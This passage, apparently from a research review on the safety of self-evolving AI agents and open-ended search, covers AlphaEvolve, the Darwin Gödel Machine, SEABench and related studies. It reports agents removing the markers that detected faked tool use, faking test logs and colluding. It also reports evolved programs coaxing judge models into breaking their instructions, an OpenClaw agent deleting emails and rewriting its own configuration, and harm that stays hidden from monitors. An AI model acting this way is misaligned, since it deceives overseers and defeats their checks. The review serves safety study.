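Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, asked whether training against the expected drift would prevent it. They trained two versions of the small model Qwen3-4B to use a coding tool on mathematics problems. They trained the first with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and the second with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that here rewarded correct answers and tool use.

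The models then solved up to five easy problems that didn't need the tool, and a record of these successes stayed in the prompt. Using the tool carried a penalty of 0.7 units, and reasoning without it carried a penalty of 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. Skipping the tool therefore made sense on easy problems, while on hard ones using it was worthwhile if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points. The table gives results on hard problems, before any easy ones and after five.

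| Model | Tool use before | Tool use after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |

Both trained versions started out more accurate than the original model and ended up slightly less accurate. Five examples in a prompt undid the benefit of the training. But the small model had learned the lost behavior, a habit of using a tool, from one round of extra training, and refusal of dangerous requests may be more deeply trained.

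In a second experiment, eight copies of Qwen3-8B decided in each of three rounds whether to collude, and every agent saw what the others had done. Collusion succeeded only if the number of agents taking part reached a set threshold. With a threshold of four, 76.8% of the untrained agents colluded at first, compared with 57.1% after DPO and 35.7% after GRPO. At thresholds of two and four, early successes encouraged other agents to join, and collusion increased. At six and eight, early failures discouraged them, and collusion often fell almost to zero. The same trained disposition could therefore weaken or strengthen, depending on what the environment rewarded.

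Training also held up well in a bargaining game where some agents had to push a number up and others had to push it down. Untrained Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1-mini broke their roles more often over the six rounds, while the DPO-trained version rarely did so in any round.

### SEABench

The before-and-after comparisons above can't always show that an agent's own changes caused a particular failure. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared each self-changing agent with an otherwise identical agent that couldn't change itself. Both worked as personal assistants for a fictional user with emails, a calendar, and medical and financial records. During a series of ordinary tasks, the self-changing agent revised its standing instructions, its memory procedures or its tools, depending on the experiment. Both agents then took a set of safety tests. The models were Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and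 GPT 5.6 Luna.

The self-changing agents failed 316 of the 720 safety tests (43.9%), and the fixed agents failed none. This gap exaggerates the effect, and the fixed agents had no failures, because the researchers' search procedure looked for tests that the fixed agent passed and the self-changing agent failed. Das and colleagues also counted failures over all the versions of the tests that the procedure tried. On that count, the self-changing agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%) and the fixed agents failed 833 (24.3%). The difference of eight points is statistically clear and a much better guide to the size of the effect, although the procedure still steered the tests towards failures.

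The agents became more useful, completing 47.2% of the test tasks compared with 35.7% for the fixed agents. Changes to tools led to failures in 55.8% of the selected tests, compared with 38.8% for changes to instructions and 37.1% for changes to memory. One agent had written a tool that hid private details only if the caller requested it. In a coding agent's code, an edit like that would look like a routine design choice.

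### Adapting agents and evolutionary searches

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) calls an agent self-evolving if its own experience updates something it will reuse, such as its weights, memory or tools. The definition doesn't require an archive or competition between candidates, and most of these experiments had neither.

| Experiment | What changed | Weights | Did the system select among candidates? |
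|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute-Zero and SEAgent | Model | Retrained | No |
| SE-Agent's strategies and the stored cases | Memory | Frozen | No |
| AFlow | Workflow | Frozen | Yes, in a tree search |
| Alignment Tipping Process, tool use | History in the prompt | Frozen after the initial training | No |
| Alignment Tipping Process, collusion | Shared history | Frozen after the initial training | No, but agents imitated one another |
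| SEABench | Instructions, memory or tools | Frozen | No |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Agent's code | Frozen | Yes, from an archive |

Competition between agents also differs from selection among candidates. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents bid for contracts and then rewrote their own strategies. Where the rules allowed deception, Qwen3-Max went from winning 12% of contracts to winning 56%, and its bids contained more false claims. Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, but each agent revised its strategy only once, and no losing strategy died out. Most agents had also deceived from the start. Even when the rules didn't mention deception, at least 84% of single-round bids contained a falsehood.

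The mechanism is more likely than the percentages to carry over to evolutionary searches. The frozen-weight experiments show that a model can refuse less, or give up a trained habit, because of what its scaffold puts in the prompt. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents can rewrite that part of the scaffold, and one evolved hyperagent kept notes much like SE-Agent's strategies. The effect could be larger or smaller in these searches. An archive lets the search return to an earlier version, while a single adapting agent must keep most of its updates. But a search also tries many more changes and favours those that raise the score, and AFlow's result is an example of what this can produce.

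### What the model never proposes

The first argument for relying on training is that, under the formula for best-of-n selection, an answer the model never gives cannot win. If training stops a model from ever writing a certain kind of code, the search cannot select it. Training clearly affects the results even when it doesn't rule a behaviour out. GRPO more than halved the initial rate of collusion, and in SEABench the failure rate on the selected tests ranged from 30.0% with GPT 5.6 Luna to 60.8% with Kimi K2.5.

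Showing that a model never gives a harmful answer is difficult. Jones and colleagues found that many requests have a small chance of drawing a harmful answer, even if the model refuses them nearly every time. To keep the chance of even one harmful answer among 2,000 candidates below 1%, the rate per candidate would have to be under about 1 in 200,000. Confirming such a rate with 95% confidence would take roughly 600,000 samples without a harmful answer.

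A measured rate of harmful output also applies only to the prompts used to measure it. Without any selection among its answers, SE-Agent's model produced harmful code for 0.6% of requests with one prompt and 20.6% with another. Safety training therefore limits harmful output for a given prompt, but the search can move to prompts where that limit is weaker. The search can also reach some harmful results through a series of edits that are each acceptable on their own.

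The Darwin Gödel Machine provides the main evidence from an actual evolutionary search. Zhang and colleagues report no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in its agents, and say that the changes to the agents mostly improved coding. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and restricted network access, and monitored their performance and code. They warn that the loop could amplify misalignment over generations if its benchmarks leave out qualities such as safety.

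Their report is good evidence that 80 rounds of selection for coding ability, with the models of the time, doesn't necessarily produce openly malicious agents, but it can't rule out rarer problems. Even if a perfect inspection of 80 independent agents had found nothing, the true rate of problem agents could still be as high as 3.7%, at 95% confidence. Real inspections can also miss problems that people aren't looking for, and the later audit of published logs reported that agents had tampered with the software around them.

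The report also does not establish whether the agents still refused what the original model would have refused. The benchmarks are ordinary programming tasks, so neither the scores nor a review of the code would directly reveal a change in refusals. SE-Agent had learned its strategies from the same kind of SWE-bench problems, and Shao and colleagues discovered its loss of refusals only when they asked it for harmful code.

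## Scoring functions and how the search games them

Selection can only favour what the evaluator measures. In AlphaEvolve, the user supplies a problem description, a starting program and an evaluation function. The first two influence what the language model proposes, while the evaluation function determines which proposals survive. The company that trained the model usually doesn't help write that function.

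When the evaluator tests only part of the task description, the search may solve only that part. One example is a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles needed to cover an n × n grid while leaving exactly one cell uncovered in every row and column. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a method that works for every n, but they scored and selected its programs only on perfect squares. The search found the optimal solution for perfect squares, but its results for other values of n were inconsistent.

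The evaluator has to encode the designer's intent, including the parts that a person would take for granted. A well-trained model may understand what the user meant, which can improve its proposals, but the outer loop will still discard a good proposal if a worse one scores higher. Researchers use the terms "objective hacking" and "reward hacking" for cases where a candidate scores well without solving the intended problem.

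### How one false score spreads

A single hacked score can redirect a search. Suppose the archive of a Darwin Gödel Machine holds ten agents, none of which has children yet. Each agent solves 40% of its tasks, but one contains a trick that raises its measured score to 80%. The system's formula for choosing parents gives that agent a 28% chance of becoming the next parent, compared with the 10% it would have if its score were accurate.

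If the agent's child inherits the trick, the outer loop picks one of the two 37% of the time. A grandchild with the trick raises the figure to 44%, and a great-grandchild raises it to about 50%, if the other nine agents still have no children. The four agents with the trick then make up less than a third of the archive but receive about half of the improvement attempts.

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests promising child agents on more tasks. If an agent was merely lucky, its score will probably fall back towards its true level. If it scored well by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator, further testing may not correct the score, because an exploit that works on the first tasks will often work on the rest.

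In AlphaEvolve's search mode, each program has to improve on the best construction found so far. If that construction is invalid and scores higher than any valid one could, no valid construction can replace it, even if the program that produced it has no descendants. The language model may also copy the trick behind the false score from a high-scoring program in its prompt.

### Loopholes in AlphaEvolve's evaluators

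Georgiev and colleagues describe several cases of what they call a "cheating phenomenon". The first occurred in the first problem they tried, which asks for a function that maximizes a certain ratio of integrals. Earlier work had proved that the ratio cannot exceed 0.411. The evaluator estimated the integrals numerically, and such estimates can be badly wrong for a function that varies wildly over short distances. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that scored above the proven limit.

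They did not rerun this experiment, but they write that they would now allow only step functions with bounded values and steps of fixed size, a restriction that had worked on related problems. This would remove the irregular functions from the search, so the evaluator would no longer have to detect them.

In the second case, the scoring rule itself was at fault. The problem was to find how few triangles a graph (a set of points with some pairs joined by edges) can have for a given share of all possible edges. AlphaEvolve had to produce 100 graphs. The evaluator plotted each one by its share of edges and its share of triangles, joined the plotted points with straight lines, and measured the area underneath. A smaller area earned a better score.

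The true minimum is a curve that bulges upwards in places, so a straight line between two points on it can pass below anything possible for a real graph. For example, one large graph can have half of all possible edges and no triangles, and another can have two-thirds of the edges and 22.2% of the triangles. Halfway between them, at 58.3% of the edges, the straight line is at 11.1% of the triangles, but the true minimum is 11.9%. AlphaEvolve placed its graphs so that the lines cut off as much of this impossible area as possible, and its score beat the known optimum.

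Georgiev and colleagues repaired the rule with two facts about graphs. Removing edges cannot create triangles, and adding edges increases the share of triangles by at most three times the increase in the share of edges. They therefore drew a horizontal line to the left of each plotted point and a line with a slope of 3 to the right, and measured the area under all of these lines. For the two graphs in the example, the value at the halfway point rises from 11.1% to 22.2%. The new rule can overestimate the minimum but never underestimate it, and the search can improve its score only by finding better graphs. With this rule, the search converged to the correct curve.

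In the third case, the evaluator relied on another language model. AlphaEvolve evolved programs for a guessing game in which a program earned 1,000 points for identifying a hidden mathematical function. It lost 1 point each time it looked up the function's value at a chosen input, and 10 points each time it asked a simple question of a model that had been given the function. Scoring one program took hundreds of such questions, so Georgiev and colleagues used a very cheap model. They had instructed it never to reveal the function, but certain phrasings made it repeat the formula in its reply. The best programs then specialised in extracting the formula quickly. The researchers restricted the replies to yes or no and counted anything else as yes. This stopped the model from revealing the formula, but its answers were still often wrong, so the score remained noisy.

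AlphaEvolve was also given a logic puzzle in which cheap models played guards, some of whom had to lie. It soon found a strategy that would always win the top prize of $110 if the guards followed their rules, but the strategy earned only $83 on average because the guard models misunderstood the complicated questions. Clearer wording raised this to $94. Later programs stopped trying to solve the puzzle and instead told the guards to drop their roles and tell the truth, which eventually earned the full $110.

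In the first two cases, the score alone was enough to reveal the hack, because mathematicians already knew what was possible. It was not enough in the guard puzzle, because a legitimate program could also have earned $110. It is also not enough when nobody knows the best possible score, as is usually the case with the open problems for which people most want such a search.

### Months spent finding hidden constraints

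The researchers closed some loopholes in advance. In a problem about convex polygons, for example, they divided the error by the square of the shortest side so that a program could not gain by moving corners very close together. Such precautions require knowing where a search is likely to go wrong, which takes time to learn.

For *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues spent nine months designing an interface for AlphaEvolve with experts inside Google DeepMind. These experts needed many months to discover the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led the search to valid solutions. Eleven outside mathematicians then used the system for three months and created more than 2,300 experiments. The researchers interviewed the mathematicians and analysed their messages and the records of their runs.

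The mathematicians usually began with a clear goal, such as fitting as many equal spheres as possible around a central one. The goal still left much unspecified, and they often noticed the gaps only when a run exploited them. One participant reported that an evolved program had defined its own type of list, with a new meaning of "length". An evaluator that checks the length of such a list gets whatever value the program's definition returns. AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluation function, but in this case it didn't need to, because the evaluator relied on the candidate's definition of length.

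A strict score can also give the search too little guidance. One participant wanted to slice all the edges of a shape with as few flat cuts as possible. A score that only counted the cuts did not show whether a program was getting closer to needing one fewer. Partial credit for slicing most of the edges would show this, but the participant warned that a 99% solution might look nothing like a complete one. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested giving partial credit with a heavy penalty for every missed edge. Every such compromise makes the score reward something the user doesn't want, which creates another possible loophole.

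The interface includes a critique agent, a language model that checks an experiment for known types of hack before the run starts. Participants found it useful, but other hacks still often appeared during the runs. Several participants therefore began with short runs to see how the search would depart from the intended goal, then corrected the evaluator and started again.

Bäuerle and colleagues work for the company that built AlphaEvolve, and they acknowledge that the evidence for some of their tools is limited. Their study is strong evidence that writing a sound evaluator is difficult even for experts, but it doesn't show how often experts fail, because it doesn't report what share of the experiments contained a hack. The participants also had no strict limits on computing power, and people who pay for every run may stop before they find the loophole.

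### Faked test logs in the Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve's evaluator is at least separate from the candidates it scores. In one experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents contained part of the scoring system and could edit it.

The experiment began with a fault in the agents' behaviour. An agent was supposed to use its command-line tool to run unit tests, which are small automatic checks on a program. Sometimes the model instead wrote a log showing that the tests had passed, without calling the tool. The fake log stayed in the model's context, so the model continued as if its code had passed.

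Zhang and colleagues tried to get the search to correct this. They created a new score for how well an agent avoided reporting tool use that hadn't happened, and let the agents edit themselves to improve it. Markers in the agent's output recorded each real use of a tool, and checking functions used these markers to detect false reports.

One agent achieved a perfect score without solving the problem. When the researchers read its code, they found that it had removed the markers, even though its instructions told it not to. The checking functions could no longer detect anything, but the agent could still invent tool results.

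Hiding the checking functions from the agents while they edited their code made objective hacking less frequent. It didn't protect the markers that the checks depended on, because those came from code the agents could change. A sounder design would have the program that executes the tools record every call in a place the agents cannot edit.

Another agent actually reduced the amount of invented tool use but did not eliminate it, so it scored lower than the agent that had removed the markers. A user who chose the highest-scoring agent would therefore have chosen the hack over the real improvement. The researchers could recognise the hack because the system records each agent's lineage and they inspected the edits by hand. This single case study shows that such a hack can happen but provides little evidence of how often.

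This search targeted a form of honesty, so the result is more worrying than a false record in geometry. Adding a safety measure to the score does not by itself make the agents safer, because the search can game that measure too.

### Whether a model can detect the hacks

A natural step is to have a model judge inspect the candidates for hacks. The Vesper framework gives this job to a separate agent. This avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, a candidate judging itself, as long as the search cannot edit the inspecting agent.

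Some hacks should be easy for an inspector to catch. In the guard puzzle, the model that wrote the programs openly described its plan as an attack on the simulation, and a judge that read this description would have had little difficulty catching it. Someone reading the code of the agent that deleted the markers could also see that it had done so against instructions.

The triangle problem would have been harder to catch. Its programs chose graphs that gave a low score, as they were supposed to, and contained no suspicious code, so an inspector that read only the programs would have had nothing to report. It would have needed to examine the scoring rule and notice that straight lines can pass below the true curve. An inspector therefore has to check the evaluator as well as the candidates, as AlphaEvolve's critique agent does before a run.

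On TRACE, a benchmark that tests how well models detect reward hacking in programming tasks, the best detection rate was 63%. A model with that rate is useful as an inspector, but it may miss many hacks in a search that produces thousands of candidates.

The search can also exploit an inspector. In both the guessing game and the guard puzzle, evolved programs found words that made a cheap language model break its instructions. AlphaEvolve attacked those models without being asked to, because the score depended on their answers. If a candidate's survival depends on a model judge that reads the candidate's text, selection likewise favors wording that misleads the judge. A stronger judge would probably be harder to mislead, but these experiments don't show how much harder.

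### Checking once or in every generation

The effect of a 63% detection rate depends on where in the search a developer uses the detector. Suppose a search finds ten different tricks, and the detector has a 63% chance of recognising each one and always returns the same result for the same trick.

If the developer uses the detector once, on the final winner, a winner that relies on a trick has a 37% chance of passing. By then the trick may have shaped much of the archive, and the developer may have to repeat the whole run. But the search hasn't favoured candidates that evade the detector, so its measured error rate is still a reasonable guide.

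The developer can instead use the detector in every generation, so that flagged candidates cannot become parents. On average this removes about six of the ten tricks before they spread, which saves much wasted effort, but the chance that it removes all ten is only 1%. If any trick the detector misses scores better than honest work, selection will favour it. A few misses can therefore dominate the result, as rare behaviours can in a long search.

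A final check with the same detector would then be worthless, because the outer loop has already removed everything that detector would flag. The winner passes whether or not it is honest. For a useful check, the developer needs a detector that played no part in the selection.

This calculation assumes that the detector misses the same tricks every time. If its misses were random, a trick would survive five inspections only 0.7% of the time. Real detectors probably fall between these extremes, since a model that doesn't understand a trick is likely to miss it again.

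False alarms also accumulate. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of legitimate candidates, a line of 15 legitimate edits, the same length as the one behind AlphaEvolve's matrix procedure, has only a 46% chance of passing every check. The archive can reduce this loss by offering other routes to the same result. But unusual candidates may be the most likely to cause false alarms, and they are the most important ones to keep in an open-ended search.

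A detected hack also shows where the evaluator is flawed. If the outer loop only discards the candidate, later candidates can find the same loophole. The mathematicians who stopped their runs and repaired the evaluator made better use of that information, though every repair takes human time.

### Four ways to protect an evaluator

Other defences don't rely on a model's judgement. They protect against different errors:

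| Defence | What it catches | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | Candidates that work only on the cases used in the search | The new cases share the evaluator's flaw, or developers select on them repeatedly |
| Hidden checks | Code written to satisfy the details of a known check | The scores reveal what the check rewards, or a candidate disables something the check needs |
| Formal proof | Any error in a precisely stated claim | The proof is too difficult, or the claim is not what people wanted |
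| Human review | Tricks that nobody anticipated | There is too much to read, and reviewers make mistakes |

Held-out tests are the standard protection against overfitting, and in EvoTrace they exposed programs whose private scores fell while their public scores rose. They would not have helped with the first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried, because the same numerical method would have been wrong on new cases too. For that kind of flaw, a second evaluator that works differently is more useful. In a problem about polynomials, the researchers measured each candidate at a limited number of points during the search and checked the results at more points afterwards. In another, they compared a fast evaluator that rounds its numbers, which makes a long search practical, with a slower one that calculates with exact fractions and can check the important results.

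Hiding the objective from a search gives limited protection, because every score reveals something about it. In one test, Georgiev and colleagues told AlphaEvolve only that a hidden evaluation function was related to number theory. Its programs still arrived at the Möbius function, a standard tool for studying prime numbers and the right one for this problem. That discovery was legitimate, but a search can find a loophole the same way. The researchers also hadn't told AlphaEvolve what the triangle problem was about, and it still found the gap under the curve.

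Formal proof gives the strongest guarantee. When AlphaEvolve found a new construction for a geometry problem in three dimensions, another AI system, Deep Think, proved a formula for its size. A third system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The proofs for four and five dimensions were too difficult to translate, so the researchers checked them by hand. Formal proof has a narrower use for coding agents. A developer could perhaps prove that an agent never writes outside a certain folder, but nobody knows how to write a theorem stating that the agent's work is useful and honest.

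Human review uncovered the fault in the triangle score and the missing markers. It also corrected a result in which AlphaEvolve seemed to have beaten a known bound on sums and products of numbers. The researchers concluded that the advantage came from the small size of the examples and would disappear in larger ones. But people can also be wrong about what the answer should be. In another polynomial problem, AlphaEvolve kept falling short of the result the mathematicians expected, and they eventually realised they had overlooked one of the problem's conditions.

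The amount of code is the greater difficulty. Bäuerle and colleagues report that a run can generate tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long. The mathematicians mostly ignored the code and looked at pictures of the objects it had produced. This works when the goal is an arrangement of spheres, which people can check without knowing how the program found it. But when the search produces a coding agent, the code is the result, and reviewers have to read it or test what it does.

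## Monitoring, interpretability and safety testing of a system that keeps changing

Evaluators can judge an evolved coding agent by reading what the model wrote while it worked, studying the model's internals, or testing the finished agent. Developers use all three methods on ordinary language models, which stay the same between inspection and use, but an open-ended search may change the system in that time.

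### Reasoning spread over many calls

Chain-of-thought monitoring, often done by another language model, usually covers one model call or one agent's work on one task. It works best when causing harm requires planning and the model writes out its plan. But an outer search loop can produce a harmful result that the model did not plan in any single call.

Consider a hypothetical lineage of bug-fixing agents in a search like the Darwin Gödel Machine:

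1. In generation 5, an agent starts to log every command it runs, so that it can learn from failures.
2. In generation 12, a task fails because of a wrong setting. A descendant adds the computer's settings to the log, which on a real developer's computer would include passwords.
3. In generation 20, a descendant moves the log into the project folder, because it kept losing the log between tasks.
4. In generation 31, a descendant attaches the log to every bug fix, so that reviewers can see how it tested the fix.

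After the fourth edit, the agent publishes passwords along with its bug fixes. The reasoning behind each edit was sensible and honest, so a monitor would have found no bad intention in any of the four calls. To spot the leak in the fourth call, a monitor would have needed to know what the second had put in the log. A monitor could also have caught the leak by reading the four edits together, or by tracing where the finished program sends the settings.

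The Darwin Gödel Machine splits the reasoning behind even a single edit between a diagnosis model and the parent agent. The diagnosis model writes a summary of the failed attempt, a list of possible improvements, a chosen proposal, an implementation suggestion and a feature request, but the outer loop passes only the last two to the parent. A monitor that reads only the parent's reasoning therefore sees an agent carrying out a request, but not the failure that led to it. The stated reason for an edit can also sound harmless. In the edit that removed the detection markers, a comment described the change as a switch to a structured format.

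Sometimes an agent misbehaves because it has lost an instruction. Sheth and colleagues cite a report about OpenClaw, a widely used software agent that was working through a person's email. The person had told it to ask for confirmation before acting. When its working memory filled up, the program condensed the earlier text and lost that instruction. The agent began deleting emails, and the person could not stop it remotely. The agent's reasoning would have looked normal to a monitor that saw only the condensed text, because the instruction was no longer there.

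The amount of text is large, but a second model could probably handle it. In the main SWE-bench run, 80 agents attempted ten tasks each, and the 41 or so that could still edit code attempted 50 more each, for a total of roughly 2,850 attempts with many model calls in each. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of the attempts, people would have to check about 29 false alarms over two weeks. The monitor can look for harmful combinations of edits by reading each lineage as a whole, because edits normally combine only within a lineage. It therefore doesn't normally need to check all of the more than 100,000 possible sets of four among 41 edits.

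All this assumes that the written reasoning reflects what drove the model's answer. How closely it does can differ between models, so a developer who switches the loop to a newer model has to measure this again. A team using a provider's model may also receive only a summary of the reasoning.

### Frozen weights and evolved code

Interpretability is easier in systems that don't change the model's weights, because what researchers learned about its internals before the run still applies in iteration 80. If they know a pattern of neural activity that accompanies deception, for example, they can look for it throughout the search, though they would have to check that it is still a reliable sign when an evolved scaffold writes the prompts. They would also need access to the weights, which Zhang and colleagues did not have for the Darwin Gödel Machine because they used commercial models through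 the providers' interfaces. In AC/DC, every merge creates new weights, so findings about the parent models may not hold for the child.

Much of an evolved agent's behavior is caused by something outside the neural network. The best agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine make several attempts at a task and ask a model to choose between them. The model's internal activations might explain why it chose one attempt over the others, but the agent makes several attempts because of its Python code.

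The outer loop chooses parents by applying a formula to the agents' scores and then making a random draw, without using a neural network. Anyone with the scores, the numbers of children and the formula can recalculate each agent's chance of becoming a parent. But this calculation doesn't show whether a high score came from a real improvement, luck or a hack.

Ecoffet and colleagues called in 2020 for automatic interpretability, meaning methods that could explain a new kind of system without years of human work. They had in mind searches that invent new types of neural network with their own learning rules. Existing methods, such as attributing decisions to particular neurons or finding the inputs that activate them, often need manual analysis and suit particular network designs. Neuroscientists have studied the brain for decades and still haven't fully explained it, and an open-ended search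 could keep producing new designs. Ecoffet and colleagues also admit that interpretability is hard to define precisely enough to turn into a machine-learning problem. As a first step, they suggest trying existing methods on agents from current searches.

Language-model systems have made part of this easier, because they mostly evolve programs and prompts that people can read. A second model can summarise what a new tool does. The developer can then test the summary by removing the code said to cause a behaviour and rerunning the agent. In the password example, deleting the edit from generation 12 should stop the leak. This gets harder when later edits depend on the deleted one. Zhang and colleagues also warn that repeated self-modification could make an agent's logic increasingly complex and hard to interpret.

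### Tracing a behaviour through its lineage

A developer can't easily tell when a trained model acquired a habit without many saved versions from training. An archive keeps every version, along with the edit that produced it. If the starting agent lacks a behaviour and the final agent has it 15 edits later, the developer can test a version near the middle to learn which half contains the responsible edit. Four such tests are enough to find it. With 60 SWE-bench tasks per test, this would cost about $1,400 at the prices in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. The developer can then find every other agent that inherited the edit and return to a version without it. This method relies on the behaviour persisting once it appears and showing up reliably in tests.

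Zhang and colleagues used their records for a check of this kind. The diagnosis model saw the hidden tests for the failed task, so it could have passed on solutions to particular problems. The researchers inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no sign that it had.

Someone has to read the record, though. According to another OpenClaw report that Sheth and colleagues cite, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. Comparing the file each day with the previous version would have revealed the additions on the first morning.

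How much a reviewer must read depends on what they want to know. At five minutes per program, a reviewer could read the 15 edits in a winner's lineage in 75 minutes, but a full run of 10,000 programs would take about 21 working weeks. The lineage alone can leave out some of an edit's sources, because an edit can draw on programs outside it. In Hyperagents, the meta-agent has access to the whole archive, so it can copy a trick from an agent that is not an ancestor. A complete record would have to include every file the meta-agent read before making an edit.

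A record of a search also isn't enough to repeat it. The models in the Darwin Gödel Machine ran at a setting that makes their answers vary, so the same prompt can lead to a different edit. Sheth and colleagues add that intermediate feedback and internal states are hard to recreate, and that a small early difference can send the search in another direction. This makes it hard to test why a search went as it did. If a researcher changes one early event and the final agent differs, the cause may be that change or chance.

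Ecoffet and colleagues propose running a search for a fixed time, copying its complete state, and continuing it as several independent runs with different random numbers. If all of ten copies later lose the same safety check, the cause was probably already present when the runs separated. If only one does, chance probably played a large part. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, ten continuations from the halfway point would cost around $110,000, assuming that the second half of a run costs as much as the first. They would still have an 82% chance of missing a problem that occurs in one run out of 50.

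### A safety certificate that expires

The condition that Sheth and colleagues give for an outdated safety check starts from an estimate of harm. Let h(A) be the harm that a result A would do, and let Mₜ be everything an observer has learned by time t. The observer's estimate of the risk from a later result is then

Rₜ(A) = E[h(A) | Mₜ]

where E stands for the average over chance. With ε as the highest acceptable risk, a certificate issued at time t fails if Rₜ(Aₜ′) ≤ ε for one later result but Rₜ(Aₜ*) > ε for a result after that.

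For example, suppose the harm is 1 if an agent exposes private data and 0 if it doesn't, so that the risk is the probability of exposure, and suppose the limit is 1%. After generation 20, a tester estimates a risk of 0.5% for an agent in generation 21 and expects the risk to grow by a tenth with each generation after that. The estimate is 0.97% for generation 28 and 1.07% for generation 29. The certificate therefore covers eight generations, and the tester has to repeat the test before the search goes past generation 28.

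Both inequalities use the estimate made at time t, so this tester knows on the day of the test when the result will expire. The formula misses a more awkward case, in which the tester expects the risk to stay at 0.5% for ever, but the agents acquire an unexpected tool in generation 25 and a new test gives 4%. The second inequality never held, because the estimate from generation 20 was 0.5% throughout. Describing this failure requires comparing the old and new estimates for the same agent. Such surprises are the paper's main concern, so the formula captures only part of its argument.

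A limit on average harm can also hide rare disasters, because a 1% chance of harm of size 1 and a 1-in-100,000 chance of harm of size 1,000 have the same average.

Sheth and colleagues recommend continuous evaluation, with benchmarks that change as the system does. They also recommend red teaming (deliberately trying to provoke failures) for the whole search as well as for single models. A developer could, for example, put a loophole in the evaluator of a trial run and count the generations until an agent exploits it.

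### From novelty to harm

Sheth and colleagues argue that open-ended systems are unpredictable by definition. Prediction error grows under the novelty condition, so they conclude that an observer who has stopped watching must, on average, have given some later result a lower probability than an earlier one.

It does not quite follow from an observer's growing prediction error that later results are less probable on average. Suppose the observer gives one result a probability of 10%, and it occurs. A later result is equally likely to be one it gave 50% or one it gave 0.1%. With the usual logarithmic measure, the average error rises from 2.3 to 3.8, but the average probability also rises, from 10% to 25%. The flaw in the inference is minor, because a growing error is already a reasonable definition of unpredictability.

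The step from unpredictability to harm needs more support. A search that designs ever stranger mazes can satisfy the novelty condition without hurting anyone. Sheth and colleagues give the example of a system that makes scientific discoveries, some of which could help people create dangerous biological agents. The danger there comes from the subject, and novelty makes it harder to foresee. People can also limit harm from a result they cannot predict by restricting which results are possible, just as a die roll is unpredictable but always falls between one and six.

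They partly concede this by acknowledging that misalignment doesn't follow from their definition either. Whether a system drifts away from human values is therefore an empirical question. The experiments on self-changing agents suggest that such drift is possible but don't show that it is inevitable.

They also contrast open-ended search with conventional reinforcement learning, where a fixed reward gives some basis for predicting what the system will do. AlphaEvolve weakens this contrast because it works towards a fixed score and still found loopholes its users had not expected.

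The learnability condition gives some reason for optimism, because it means that continued observation makes an open-ended system easier to predict. The system is hardest to predict for someone who tests it once and then stops, which supports the recommendation to evaluate it continuously.

### Speed, novelty and safety

Sheth and colleagues also propose an "impossible triangle" of speed (the rate at which a system produces results), novelty and safety, in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. They cite OpenClaw as evidence. It reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days, while its public collection of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the collection.

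The example illustrates growth outpacing security work well, but it doesn't show that the conflict is unavoidable. A badly designed search can be slow, repetitive and unsafe at once, so its developers could improve all three. A faster safety test could also let a search check more candidates in the same time. A trade-off becomes unavoidable only after developers have exhausted such improvements, and Sheth and colleagues do not prove that any system has reached that point.

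The triangle is easier to defend as practical advice. Safety tests take time, and a developer with a fixed budget has to decide how much to spend on them. Sheth and colleagues want developers to make this choice openly and adapt it to the application. They would allow freer exploration in art and games than in drug discovery, where mistakes can be severe or irreversible.

Some researchers expect groups of agents to develop cooperative behaviour on their own, which might make the system safer without outside control. Sheth and colleagues, who also answer two other alternative views, reply that coordination in a controlled experiment may not last in a longer or less restricted one, and that groups can amplify failures. The collusion experiment by Han and colleagues supports this, since its agents coordinated against the interests of the people they were supposed to serve whenever the rewards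 favoured it.

Others regard open-ended search as a safety tool, because it can generate varied attacks that expose a model's weaknesses. Sheth and colleagues agree that this is an important benefit, but say a search may still fail in ways nobody has tested. The two positions are compatible, since a search for attacks also produces results that need careful handling.

The most sceptical view is that nobody can reliably constrain an open-ended system, so safety rules will either fail or make it useless, and that too much caution delays valuable discoveries. Sheth and colleagues reply that they want early analysis of the risks, not a general restriction, and that finding problems early may prevent harsher regulation later. This reply addresses the worry about delay better than it addresses the claim that control is impossible. If that claim were true, early analysis would reveal the danger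 but offer no way to reduce it, leaving only the choice of whether to run the system.

### The price of testing every agent

The Darwin Gödel Machine gives some idea of what continuous testing would cost. Zhang and colleagues estimate that running an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost $350, or nearly $6 per task. At that rate, testing all 80 agents on the full 200 tasks would have cost about $93,000. The whole run cost about $22,000 because agents were tested in stages, with most of the money spent on those that had passed the first ten tasks.

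A safety test would add to that cost. The rarer the failure a developer wants to rule out, the more test tasks are needed. The table shows the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, if an agent passes every task. It also shows the cost of testing all 41 or so working agents from the run. The two prices are for SWE-bench tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and for the much shorter Polyglot tasks with o3-mini, which cost about $5 for 60.

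| Tasks per agent, all passed | Highest plausible failure rate | Cost at the SWE-bench price | Cost at the Polyglot price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | $14,000 | $200 |
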